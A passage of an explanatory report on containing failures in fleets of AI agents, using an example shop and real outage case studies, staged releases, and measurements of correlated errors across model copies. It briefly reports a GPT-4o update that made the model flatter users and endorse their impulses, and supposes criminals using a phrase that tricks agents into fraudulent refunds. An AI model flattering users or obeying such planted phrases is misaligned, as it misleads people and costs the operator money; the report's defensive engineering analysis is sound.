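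The software that enforces the limits can also fail. On 9 April 2026, a defect at GitHub applied one installation's rate limit to every user of its coding agent. About 84% of requests to start an agent session were delayed, according to GitHub (2026), and waits reached 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. A second defect kept the limit in force after it should have expired, so the outage kept recurring. GitHub now uses separate credentials for each installation.

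Agents can also crowd out people. GitHub's monthly commits (saved sets of code changes) rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. GitHub (2026) attributes much of its traffic growth to AI-assisted and agentic work, but doesn't give agents' share of the traffic. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that the company first planned for ten times its capacity, and by February 2026 was preparing for 30 times its scale at that time.

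Two floods of automated traffic at GitHub show how much a partition can help. On 27 April, a scraper used more than 600,000 network addresses to get around the rate limits. It produced 30% of the day's searches within four hours, and at the peak up to 65% of some kinds of search failed. On 8 June, another flood hit servers that GitHub reserves for users who are not signed in. GitHub (2026) reports that about 17% of these users' requests to the affected pages failed, but signed-in users noticed nothing.

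The shop should likewise reserve some of the payment service's capacity for its staff, who will need it most when they have to reverse the agents' mistakes. It can do this only if agents and staff use separate accounts.

### Counting harm instead of actions

A budget that counts actions doesn't measure how serious they are. Deleting one database can do more damage than a thousand edits to product descriptions. Google had a similar problem when it measured server capacity in requests per second, because some requests need far more work than others. It now mostly measures processor time.

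The shop can also measure harm more directly by budgeting dollars refunded, records deleted and people emailed. A command that would exceed the deletion budget then fails. With separate budgets, the shop doesn't have to decide how many wrong emails are as bad as one lost order. But actions that can replace one another, such as refunds and store credit, should share a budget.

Some harm doesn't come in units that a rate limit or action budget can usefully cap. In the earlier example of false warranty advice, limiting messages would reduce wrong answers only by reducing right ones too.

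### Limits against the five routes

Limits work best against overload, if they are low enough. When a GitHub database became overloaded on 26 August 2026, engineers first set the limits on incoming work slightly too high to protect it, then had to restore traffic slowly by hand (GitHub, 2026). The right limit depends on the system's capacity, which may have changed, as it had at Exchange Online. A limit in one place can also move the overload elsewhere. Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* warns of this in systems that restrict traffic only where it enters.

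When a shared dependency loses part of its capacity, priority classes can reserve what remains for the most urgent work, but they don't help in a complete outage.

An action budget caps the damage from a bad release or a triggered flaw in every cell at once, including damage that no breaker detects. Like a breaker, it should be separate from the harness. The cap can't be lower than the amount of legitimate work, so the protection is strong for rare actions such as account closures and weak for common ones such as refunds.

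Rate limits on messages slow failures that spread from agent to agent. If each affected agent can pass a harmful instruction to only one new agent an hour, the number of affected agents doubles every hour. Starting from one agent, the instruction takes about ten hours to reach a fleet of 1,000.

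## Releasing changes to a few cells first

A staged release gives a change to a few cells and waits before giving it to the rest, to try to stop a bad change from reaching every cell. If a bad change still reaches them all, an action budget caps the damage.

### How a staged release works

Suppose the example shop rewrites its agents' system prompt. It first installs the new prompt in one cell of 50 agents, called the canary, and waits. If nothing goes wrong, it installs the prompt in more cells in increasingly large waves, waiting after each one. If the new prompt makes every action wrong and staff take an hour to notice, the canary takes 18,000 wrong actions, compared with 360,000 across the fleet if the shop had installed the prompt in all 20 cells at once.

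Software usually decides whether the next wave begins. At Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a change moves to the next stage only if errors and delays stay within strict limits, according to Tiwari and colleagues. Each check also covers the stages the change has already passed. If a check fails, software can roll the service back to the "last known good" configuration, a saved copy from the latest release that completed every stage.

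The cells that don't have the change yet are useful for comparison. When more customers than usual ask for a human on Monday, the cause is probably the new prompt if the increase is only in the canary cell, or something about Monday if it is in all 20 cells.

The shop should assign a new version by cell rather than by call. If it sent a random 5% of model calls to a new model, a task of 40 calls would have an 87% chance of using the new model at least once, so most customers would be part of the experiment.

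A canary cell that handles only small orders limits the harm from a faulty change, but never tests large refunds. An operator choosing a canary cell also has to know what work it really does. In July 2025 OpenAI deployed a faulty change to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), the cluster also managed some live work, so ChatGPT's search feature had far more errors than usual for about 35 minutes.

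Each machine can also check new data before using it. If a file is incomplete, too large or in the wrong format, the machine rejects it and keeps using the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no usable old file, the machine can either carry on without the feature (fail open) or stop (fail closed). The shop's agents could safely greet customers without the greeting template, but they shouldn't issue refunds without the refund rules.

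A rollback restores the old version but does not undo what the agents did while running the new one. The wait between waves should therefore be long enough for harm to show. A crash shows within seconds, but a wrong refund may not appear in the accounts for days.

### Data that spread in seconds

Many operators stage their software releases but send data and settings to every machine at once. The security company CrowdStrike did this in July 2024, when a faulty data file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed repair by hand.

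Four large outages in 2025 involved data or settings. The times in the table come from the operators' own reports.

| Outage | What spread | Speed of spread | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June | A policy with blank fields | Seconds | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October | Incompatible customer settings | Minutes, in stages | 8 hours 24 minutes |
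| Cloudflare, 18 November | A data file that was too large | Minutes | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in full |
| Cloudflare, 5 December | A command to turn off a testing tool | About a minute | 25 minutes |

Google's outage began in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May Google added a new check and released the code region by region. The code would crash if a policy had blank fields, but no existing policy used the new check, so the release went smoothly. Two weeks later a new policy with blank fields entered the database. The database copied it around the world, and Service Control crashed in every region.

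According to Google's full report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had used a prebuilt switch to turn off the new check everywhere. Servers restarting in the largest regions then overloaded the database because they had no random delay between attempts.

Google concluded that the code should have had a feature flag, a setting that turns on installed code for chosen users. With a flag, Google could have staged the first use of the code as well as its installation. Similarly, if the shop's new returns policy takes effect on 1 December, it should start in one cell on that date, even if all 20 cells have had the text since October.

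Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a data file to help tell bots from people. It makes a new version every few minutes and sends it to its whole network. On 18 November, Cloudflare was gradually updating the permissions on the database it uses to make this file. The updated parts of the database returned duplicate entries, which pushed the file past a fixed limit, and the software that read it crashed.

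The gradual update made the outage harder to understand. Every five minutes, either an updated or an old part of the database produced the file, so the network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers first suspected an attack. Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but their sites scored every visitor as certainly a bot, and sites that blocked bots turned real people away. An agent fleet can also produce either errors or wrong results, and a check that counts only errors would miss the wrong results.

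The December outage began while Cloudflare was gradually releasing an urgent security fix. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the fix, so engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch, and that command went to all servers within seconds. Cloudflare had used the switch many times, but never on this type of rule, and doing so triggered a years-old defect that made affected servers return errors. The failure hit customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, according to Cloudflare (2025).

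### Stages that let a bad change through

Tiwari and colleagues write that the change behind Microsoft's October outage went through every stage and passed every check. Their account is later and more detailed than Microsoft's early explanation, quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage*, that a software defect let the change bypass safety checks.

The settings contained a fault that crashed servers only during a clean-up step, which ran after the health checks. By then the release had finished worldwide, so the system had saved the change as the new "last known good" configuration. An automatic rollback would have restored the same fault.

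Microsoft has since made servers finish all processing before they report success, so that problems appear within ten seconds at each stage. It also added stages and longer waits, so a worldwide change now takes about 45 minutes instead of 5–10. Staff can now restore any earlier saved version, not only the latest. The shop could keep several old prompts and mark one as "good" only after a week without trouble.

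Three weeks earlier, on 9 October, engineers had bypassed the stages while manually cleaning up faulty customer data that the protection system had blocked, and the faulty data spread. About 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa became unavailable. Microsoft now sends clean-ups through the same stages as any other change.

Pausing a staged release can also undo the staging. In September 2026 Microsoft had temporarily stopped operating system updates for a group of network gateways. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed within a short time, and the restarting gateways overloaded the service that supplies their settings. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) lists more than 30 affected regions. Some gateways also reported themselves healthy before they had their settings back, so the update moved on to their backups too early, and neither the gateways nor their backups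 could connect.

Those gateways recovered before Microsoft repaired the service. After about 30 minutes without an answer, they loaded the last good settings from their own storage and reconnected. If the shop instead keeps its old prompts only in a central database, an outage of that database also blocks the rollback.

### What a slow release gains

At 11:41 AM Pacific time on 20 February 2026, a fault in AWS Direct Connect, which links companies' own networks to AWS, began cutting some customers' connections in Northern Virginia. AWS (2026) wrote that its automated deployment takes about 12 hours, "so impact stayed limited to a subset of customers" until broader effects appeared at about 3 PM. Engineers found the cause by 4:45 PM and restored the last connections an hour later.

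The newsletter Outage Roundup (2026) contrasts this case with the Google and Cloudflare outages and takes it as support for slow releases. It supports them less strongly than it first appears. The slow release delayed the wider damage by about three hours but did not prevent it, apparently because nobody recognised the fault in that time. AWS's first public notice came at 4:38 PM. AWS does not say how many customers lost connections, so the benefit is hard to measure.

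Cloudflare had an outage on the same day, caused by work meant to make changes safer. The work was part of "Code Orange: Fail Small", a programme Cloudflare started after the November outage, which included replacing risky manual steps with automatic ones. One new automatic task was supposed to remove internet addresses that customers no longer wanted to use through Cloudflare. A mistake in its query returned every customer's addresses, and the task began deleting them all.

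*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the task withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total, in 50 minutes. At that rate it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours, but an engineer stopped it first. Tuber and Trumic say the outage lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, although their timeline covers an hour less.

Cloudflare had tested what happens when a customer removes an address, but not when a program does so without a request. Two parts of Code Orange were unfinished. Changes to the address database still took effect across the network immediately, and Cloudflare did not yet have its planned system for returning to a saved copy of the data. About 300 blocks had also lost their settings, which engineers had to restore separately. Cloudflare also planned a circuit breaker to stop changes that happen too fast or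 too broadly.

A faulty agent might damage data shared by everyone, and a staged software release can't contain that damage. A canary cell therefore needs its own database and access only to its own customers.

Cloudflare finished Code Orange in spring 2026. It now uses a tool called Snapstone to release most settings changes gradually, with automatic rollback. The system that runs customers' code now has separate copies for different groups of customers, and updates reach a group of free customers first. Cloudflare released changes to this system more than 50 times in one week, so staged releases can still be frequent. The company says this work would have prevented the November and December outages, which is plausible because each bad change broke servers almost as soon as it arrived.

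### Prompts and models are changes too

An operator can alter what every agent does without changing any ordinary code, by replacing the model weights, editing a line in the system prompt, rewording a tool description or making a safety filter stricter. When such a change causes a problem, it usually makes answers somewhat worse rather than crashing a server, so the problem is harder to notice.

| Change | Who received it | Why tests missed it | Time until reversed |
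|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT users | No test before release measured flattery | About 5 days |
| Lower reasoning effort by default, March 2026 | Claude Code users on two models | Tests showed only a slight loss | 34 days |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning, March 2026 | Users who resumed a session after an hour | The fault appeared only in such sessions | 15 days |
| Limits on answer length, April 2026 | Claude Code users on three models | The first set of tests showed no loss | 4 days |

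An OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial results were good. The trial measured things like thumbs-up ratings, which flattery tends to raise, so a larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the release.

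The rollout took two days, and the problem was clear two days after it ended. OpenAI first added instructions to the system prompt, which quickly reduced the worst effects, and then spent about 24 hours returning everyone to the old model. Prompts are much faster to replace than models, so an operator can use one as a temporary fix, but a hurried prompt change is also a release to the whole fleet.

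OpenAI has since committed to treating bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when trial results look good. In September 2026 it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This kind of check comes before the canary and is the only stage where a fault harms no users.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the three changes to Claude Code. The program should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned after a long break, but a fault made it do so at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The fault passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid it from engineers who tried to reproduce it.

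Anthropic had tested the limits on answer length internally for weeks. After users complained, it ran a wider set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. Because the three changes began at different times and affected different users, their combined effect looked like general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic has promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

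A canary cell can reveal a drop of a few percentage points in the share of cases agents settle correctly, if staff can check enough of them. Suppose agents normally settle 80% of cases correctly and a new prompt lowers that to 77%. In a sample of 1,600 cases, the share settled correctly has a standard deviation of one percentage point, so a three-point drop stands out. If each agent completes 200 cases a day, a cell of 50 agents completes 10,000 and can supply the sample in less than four hours. Checking whether those cases were settled correctly takes much longer. At five minutes each, 1,600 cases require 133 hours of staff time.

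Cells offer less protection against changes that the model provider makes. The shop can choose when each cell moves to a new model, but it doesn't control the servers that run the model. In August and September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. One fault corrupted output, another came from a compiler and the third sent requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ (2025) reports that the routing fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour.

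That fault started small, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests on 5 August, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report. It stayed limited until a load-balancing change on 29 August made it much more common. Anthropic had in effect run a very small canary for more than three weeks without recognising the problem. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request go to the wrong server, because people make many requests and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

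A provider's bad release can also stop agents completely. In July 2026 an incompatible settings update at OpenAI caused errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the service that other companies' agents use, for 51 minutes and then for another 34 (OpenAI (2026)). The shop could catch less obvious changes by running the same test cases every day, even when it has changed nothing itself.

### Flaws too rare for a canary

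If a flaw appears in a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it appears at least once in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A flaw that appears once in 100,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the canary cell's 10,000 tasks a day, but about an 86% chance of appearing in the whole fleet's 200,000. The shop will therefore probably see nothing in the canary on the first day, release the change to the whole fleet, and meet the flaw within a day or so.

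Waves improve these odds because each adds more tasks. The table assumes that the shop enlarges the release once a day.

| Day | Cells with the change | Tasks completed with it by the end of the day | Chance of having seen a 1-in-10,000 flaw | Chance of having seen a 1-in-100,000 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 30,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 3 | 5 | 80,000 | over 99% | 55% |
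| 4 | 10 | 180,000 | over 99% | 83% |
| 5 | 20 | 380,000 | over 99% | 98% |

A day without failures in the canary cell does not rule out a rare flaw. Under the statistical rule of three, if none of n tasks fails, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. For the 10,000 tasks the cell handles in a day, that limit is about one in 3,300, and a flaw just under it would cause about 60 failures a day across the fleet. To rule out a 1-in-100,000 flaw with the same confidence, the canary cell would have to run for 30 days without a failure.

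Staff must also recognise the flaw when it occurs. If they notice only one wrong refund in ten, their chance of catching the 1-in-100,000 flaw in the canary on the first day falls from 10% to 1%. Whether this matters depends on the harm. Two wrong refunds a day across the fleet are a nuisance, but two deleted customer databases a day would be a disaster, so rare, severe actions need a budget or a human check however well the canary performs.

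The formula assumes that triggers arrive at random. A date, a sales campaign or a load that occurs only at the busiest hour will reach the canary at the same time as the other cells, so a longer wait helps only if the trigger occurs during the wait. The defect behind the Exchange Online outage, for example, got through a gradual release that took several weeks, and stayed dormant until the load on each server rose in November 2026. The shop can sometimes bring the trigger forward. Before it sends a marketing email, it can give test agents several hundred likely replies and check whether any agent issues a refund twice.

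Microsoft does something similar by generating strange combinations of settings. Tiwari and colleagues also describe a process called Food Taster, due in January 2026, which loads each new configuration on a server before the processes that serve customers do. Food Taster handles no traffic, so if it crashes, customers aren't affected. For agents, the closest equivalent is a test copy whose refund tool records requests without paying them, though this finds only flaws that the test cases trigger.

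### When a fix is urgent

Some changes are much less useful if they are released slowly. Cloudflare sends out its bot data every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. The December outage began while Cloudflare was working on a security flaw in software used by many websites.

Suppose criminals discover a phrase that tricks the shop's agents, and use it to obtain 30 fraudulent refunds an hour. The shop has a new filter that blocks the phrase. If it spreads the filter evenly over 12 hours, half the fleet is unprotected on average and the shop pays 180 fraudulent refunds. If it installs the filter everywhere at once, it pays none, but the filter may be faulty. With a 2% chance that it stops the whole fleet for 25 minutes, as long as Cloudflare's December outage, the average cost is

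0.02 × 25 × 6,000 = 3,000 missed actions.

Installing the change everywhere at once is better only if a fraudulent refund does more than about 17 times as much damage as a missed action. That could easily be true, because the agents can complete many missed actions later.

But the shop would do better than either of these by giving the filter to one cell, waiting ten minutes and then installing it everywhere. About five fraudulent refunds go through during the delay. In that time the cell takes 3,000 actions, enough to show whether the filter stops agents from working. Cloudflare's automatic alerts in December came within three minutes of the change, so even a five-minute canary would probably have caught that fault. But ten minutes covers only about 70 tasks, too few to reveal a filter that wrongly blocks one customer in 1,000, so the shop should keep watching after the full release and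 have the old filter ready.

Emergency tools need testing too, because people use them in a hurry and in unplanned situations. Cloudflare's staff followed the standard procedure for their kill switch in December, and the switch caused the outage. On 7 April 2026 more than 200 of them practised the company's emergency procedures, which now include backup ways to log in to 18 important services during an outage. The shop could run a smaller drill by rolling back one cell every month, when nothing is wrong.

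## Why agents that share a model fail together

If nothing triggers a flaw during a staged release, the flaw reaches all 20 cells of the example fleet. If one agent is very likely to misread the amount in an oddly formatted refund request, so are the other 999, because they all run the same weights. This is true even if nothing passes between the cells.

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call the joint failure of agents that share a model "monoculture collapse". It happens only when a trigger reaches many agents within a short time and they respond to it alike. Cells can limit how many agents a trigger reaches, but they don't make the agents any less alike.

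### How far a trigger reaches

| Trigger | Example in the shop | Do cells limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's input | A corrupt photo of a broken lamp | Yes, to that customer's cell |
| Public content that many agents read | A courier's web page with a wrong returns address | Only if the cells read it at different times |
| A date | 29 February | No |
| A world event | A postal strike that delays thousands of parcels | Only if it is local and each cell serves one region |
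| A broken or impossible task given to many agents | An order to email invoices that don't exist | Yes, if the shop tries it in one cell first |

The shop can stage public content like a release, so that it reaches the cells gradually. Suppose each cell keeps its own copy of the courier's page and refreshes it once an hour, with the refreshes three minutes apart. Ten minutes after a mistake appears on the page, only three or four cells have read it. But some agents then work with information that is nearly an hour old.

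How the shop assigns customers to cells affects how many cells a world event reaches. A rule that scrambles customer numbers spreads the load evenly, but it also spreads every local event across all 20 cells. If each cell served one region, a strike in one city would affect only one or two cells, though those cells would also be overloaded more easily.

Partitions don't contain a bug triggered by the date, as Microsoft found in 2012. It had divided its Azure cloud into clusters of about 1,000 servers and given each cluster its own management software, so that certain faults would stay inside one cluster. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) explains that a small program in each virtual machine created a security certificate valid for one year, and calculated the end date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012, it tried to create certificates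 that ran until 29 February 2013, a date that doesn't exist. The attempt failed and the program shut down.

From midnight UTC, this happened to new virtual machines in any cluster that ran the program. After three failed starts, which took 75 minutes, the management software wrongly marked the server as broken and moved its virtual machines to other servers. They failed there in the same way, so the common cause started a cascade within clusters. Each cluster had a safeguard, much like a circuit breaker, that stopped these moves once enough servers had failed. Just under three hours after midnight, Microsoft blocked customers from starting or changing applications in every cluster worldwide, which it had never done before.

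Most applications that were already running stayed up, because the fault affected only virtual machines that had to start that day. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Azure Suffering Major Outage* (2012) reports an early Microsoft estimate that the fault affected fewer than 3.8% of hosted services. Storage clusters were unaffected because they didn't run the faulty program. The damage therefore depended on what each machine was running and doing at the time, not on the boundaries between clusters.

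An agent's harness can have the same defect. If the shop's code calculates a one-year warranty by adding one to the year, it will fail in all 20 cells on 29 February 2028. The shop can look for such defects now by setting a test agent's clock forward.

### The beta-factor model

The earlier calculation for two components used the beta-factor model, which is common in the nuclear industry and elsewhere. If each component fails with probability p, and a fraction β of its failures have a shared cause, then both components fail from that cause with probability β × p, and each fails from its own causes with probability (1 − β) × p.

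Suppose each of the shop's 1,000 agents has a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day, and β is 0.1. Each agent then fails from its own causes with probability 0.0009, and the shared cause strikes with probability 0.0001. The average number of failures a day is

1,000 × 0.0009 + 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

This is the same average as if all failures were independent, but the bad days are very different.

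| | All failures independent | A tenth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a day | about 1 in 9 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in a day | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that this happens within a year | effectively zero | 3.6% |

The 3.6% is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the shop should expect 10,000 failures in either case. With a shared cause, about 1,000 of them come on a single day. Most years don't include such a day, so the shop can learn very little about β from a year of ordinary failure records.

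The chance that all the cells fail together, β × p, doesn't depend on the number of cells. If the shop split its 20 cells into 100, or gave every agent its own cell, the chance would still be 1 in 10,000 a day. If it doubled the fleet, the chance would stay the same, but twice as many agents would fail.

Cells do help if each shared cause stays inside one of them. Suppose every shared cause is like the corrupt photo and disables only the 50 agents in one cell, again with a chance of 0.0001 a day for each cell. The shop then has about a 52% chance of losing at least one cell in a year, but practically no chance of losing all 20 on the same day. The average loss from shared causes is still 0.1 agents a day. A shop can usually cope much better with losing 50 agents every year or two than with losing all 1,000 once in 27 years.

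The value of 0.1 for β is an assumption. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, gives an expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design. The paper's own estimate for a panel of nine AI judges is about 0.46, even though the judges came from seven model families. With the shop's failure rate, the chance of a total failure within a year would be about 0.2% at the lowest of these values and 15% at the highest. Neither source applies directly to the shop. The standard's range is for equipment of diverse design, but the shop's agents are identical. The judges all reviewed the same material, while the shop's agents mostly work on different cases.

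### How alike copies of one model behave

Researchers can measure how similarly copies of a model behave by giving the model the same task many times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) did this with 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and software checked whether the right records had changed.

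GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of its runs. If each run had independently had that chance of success, the probability of 20 failures in a row on a particular task would have been about 1 in 40 million. But the model failed all 20 runs on 147 of the tasks.

| Model | Average failure rate | Tasks failed in all 20 runs | Tasks completed in all 20 runs | Chance that a second copy fails where the first has failed |
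|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42% | 147 | 231 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 106 | 241 | 88% |
| Kimi-K3 | 43% | 31 | 68 | 70% |

The last column, estimated from the published averages and standard errors, shows how little the shop would gain by passing a failed case to an agent in another cell. The second agent would succeed about 9% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 30% with Kimi-K3, although the two models have almost the same average failure rate.

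That doesn't make Kimi-K3 the better choice, since it completes far fewer tasks every time. Consistent failures are also easier to find before release. If a model always fails at a certain kind of refund, one test case reveals the problem, and the shop can send those refunds to its staff. A single test will usually miss a failure that occurs in one run out of 20.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* measured how often pairs of agents running on the same model failed the same missions. One agent failed 39% of its missions and the other 37%. If these failures had been independent, both agents would have failed in about 24% of the missions where at least one did. The actual figure was 90%, or 2,177 of 2,418 missions. In this test the first agent handed its work to the second, so some errors may have passed between them. But the same effect appeared when neither agent could read the other's output.

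Some of this overlap would occur in any group of workers, because some tasks are hard for everyone. These figures don't separate failures caused by hard tasks from those caused by flaws in the model. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, since a different model may not help with a task that is hard for all of them. It matters less for the blast radius, because if a task the agents can't do reaches all 20 cells, they fail in all 20 whatever the cause.

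*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) provides the closest evidence on flawed tasks. It tests whether agents know when to go ahead with an analysis, stop or divert. On the tasks where diverting was correct, 11 of 13 agents didn't get all three attempts right on any task, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. If the shop gave such a task to its whole fleet, most agents would probably mishandle it, and many would do so again if they retried.

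Agreement between copies is weak evidence that they are right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found across 8,000 runs that an agent was right on 82–87% of tasks when it took nearly the same steps each time, against 41–65% when its steps varied widely. But on hard tasks, three of the four models were more often wrong when they were consistent.

This weakens any check in which copies vote. Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time and half of its errors have a shared cause. A majority vote among three copies would be wrong 5.7% of the time, compared with 2.8% if their errors were independent. Even a vote among 1,000 copies would be wrong at least 5% of the time. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) similarly applies the beta-factor model to three voting agents, and adds that extra agents also can't correct a defect in the rule that combines their votes.

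### Does randomness scatter the errors?

Agents choose their words partly at random, so their errors might differ from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested this with 60,000 runs of coding agents. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which the software should always pick the most likely word. Rounding and the way servers group requests still introduce small differences, which grow as the agent reads its own earlier output.

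But the runs often reached the same result by different routes. The coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on average. Over five runs, it solved 49% of the tasks every time and 24% never, so all five results agreed on about 73% of tasks. If each run had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each task, all five would have agreed on about 11%. Another coding model, DeepSWE-preview, ran at a temperature of 1, which makes word choice much more random, and its results still agreed on about 63% of tasks.

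Other tests show how often copies of a model disagree. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had models carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) repeated tasks from the benchmarks Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench.

| Test | Runs per task | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| *AeroCopilotBench*, 12 models | 3 | 31% |
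| Agents' Last Exam, five models | 5 | 18–46% |
| Terminal-Bench, five models | 5 | 27–42% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 25% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 32% |
| Li and colleagues, Kimi-K3 | 20 | 80% |

More runs give more chances for a mixed result, so the low figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are especially notable. The measurements are also noisy. When Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice with the same settings, 25% of tasks had mixed results in one round and 46% in the other, which used a subset of the tasks.

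A better measure for comparing tests is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. It would be 0 if every task had the same chance of success, and 1 if all copies always got the same result on a given task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found values from 0.30 to 0.77 for different models on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Sediqin and colleagues found 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results of Li and colleagues imply about 0.47 for Kimi-K3 and 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra. Randomness therefore stops copies from sharing many errors in some models, but rather few in others.

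Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on the median task hardly changed between runs, but its scores on tasks with mixed results changed a great deal. In a fleet running on such a model, nearly every agent would mishandle some triggers, while success on others would vary by chance from agent to agent.

Even when each agent fails at random, the failures affect every cell, as with the 300 double refunds in the marketing example. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, shows how such randomness averages out. Of the models tested, Claude Fable 5.1 varied most between runs of the same task, but its overall score was the most stable, moving by only about 0.4 points.

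Randomness helps more when someone notices the failure and tries again. For most of the models *AeroCopilotBench* tested, more than half of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in another run of the same task, so a retry could have recovered many of them. But Li and colleagues found that 81% of failed runs ended normally after at least one action that changed records, so the shop would often have no obvious sign that it should retry.

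### Does context scatter them?

In most of these tests every copy received the same task, while the shop's agents have different customers, orders and conversations. These differences can reduce the number of agents that fail together. Suppose the phrase in the marketing email causes a double refund only when the customer has two open orders, as 10% of customers do. If the chance in those cases is still 30%, about 30 agents issue a double refund instead of 300, and four of the 20 cells will probably have none at all. The failure is much smaller but still not confined to one cell.

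Different information can also make agents more alike. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. All the investors ran on language models with the same instructions. When the fund was clearly strong, none of them withdrew. When its condition was middling, it made sense for each investor to do whatever the others did. The identical agents split, because the instructions gave no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

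The researchers then gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. The agents had been divided, but their expectations now became more similar and they tended to take the same action. The private information gave each agent a reason to choose, and most of those reasons favored the same action.

This suggests that the shop's agents will disagree on a borderline refund but act alike on a request that the model clearly misreads. It also suggests that adding customer details to each agent's context won't necessarily make the agents' errors more independent. But the experiment covered only one kind of decision and didn't test agents that answer customers.

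*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which all agents read misleading commentary from the same pool. The resulting price errors grew with the share of agents that used language models, whatever their model family, instead of averaging out. The agents also started with identical portfolios, so many ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Agents in the shop could likewise run out of budget together if they all started work at nine with the same hourly budget.

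### Warnings about AI trading

Central banks worry about shared models because little in a financial market stops one firm's agents from affecting another's. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warned that if many firms relied on a small number of AI models or data sets, they could take similar positions and act alike under stress. Firms that trade with borrowed money might then all have to sell at once, which would push prices down further. A shared error in models that assess loans could also cause many banks to misjudge the same risk.

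The Bank also said AI could have the opposite effect. It could help firms manage their risks, so that fewer have to sell in a crisis, and fund managers could use it to tailor portfolios more closely to each client, which would make investors less alike. The Bank concluded that the practical effects were uncertain.

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, announced a simulation that will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with ones that follow fixed rules (*Project Logos*, 2026). The BIS will look for conditions that amplify or dampen correlated decisions. The announcement describes such correlation as a possible risk and contains no results.

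Later that month Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. AI agents are not known to have caused a crash, so the concern rests on simulations and on how markets work.

In a market, failures can also spread from one agent to another, which cells can prevent in the shop. Two trading firms may share no software or data except the price of a bond. If bad news makes agents at both firms sell, the price falls, which may trigger selling by agents at a third firm that never read the news. The common cause has then started a cascade, and no firm can stop it by isolating its own agents. In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden asked whether markets need controls like circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading everywhere if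 faulty models caused a meltdown.

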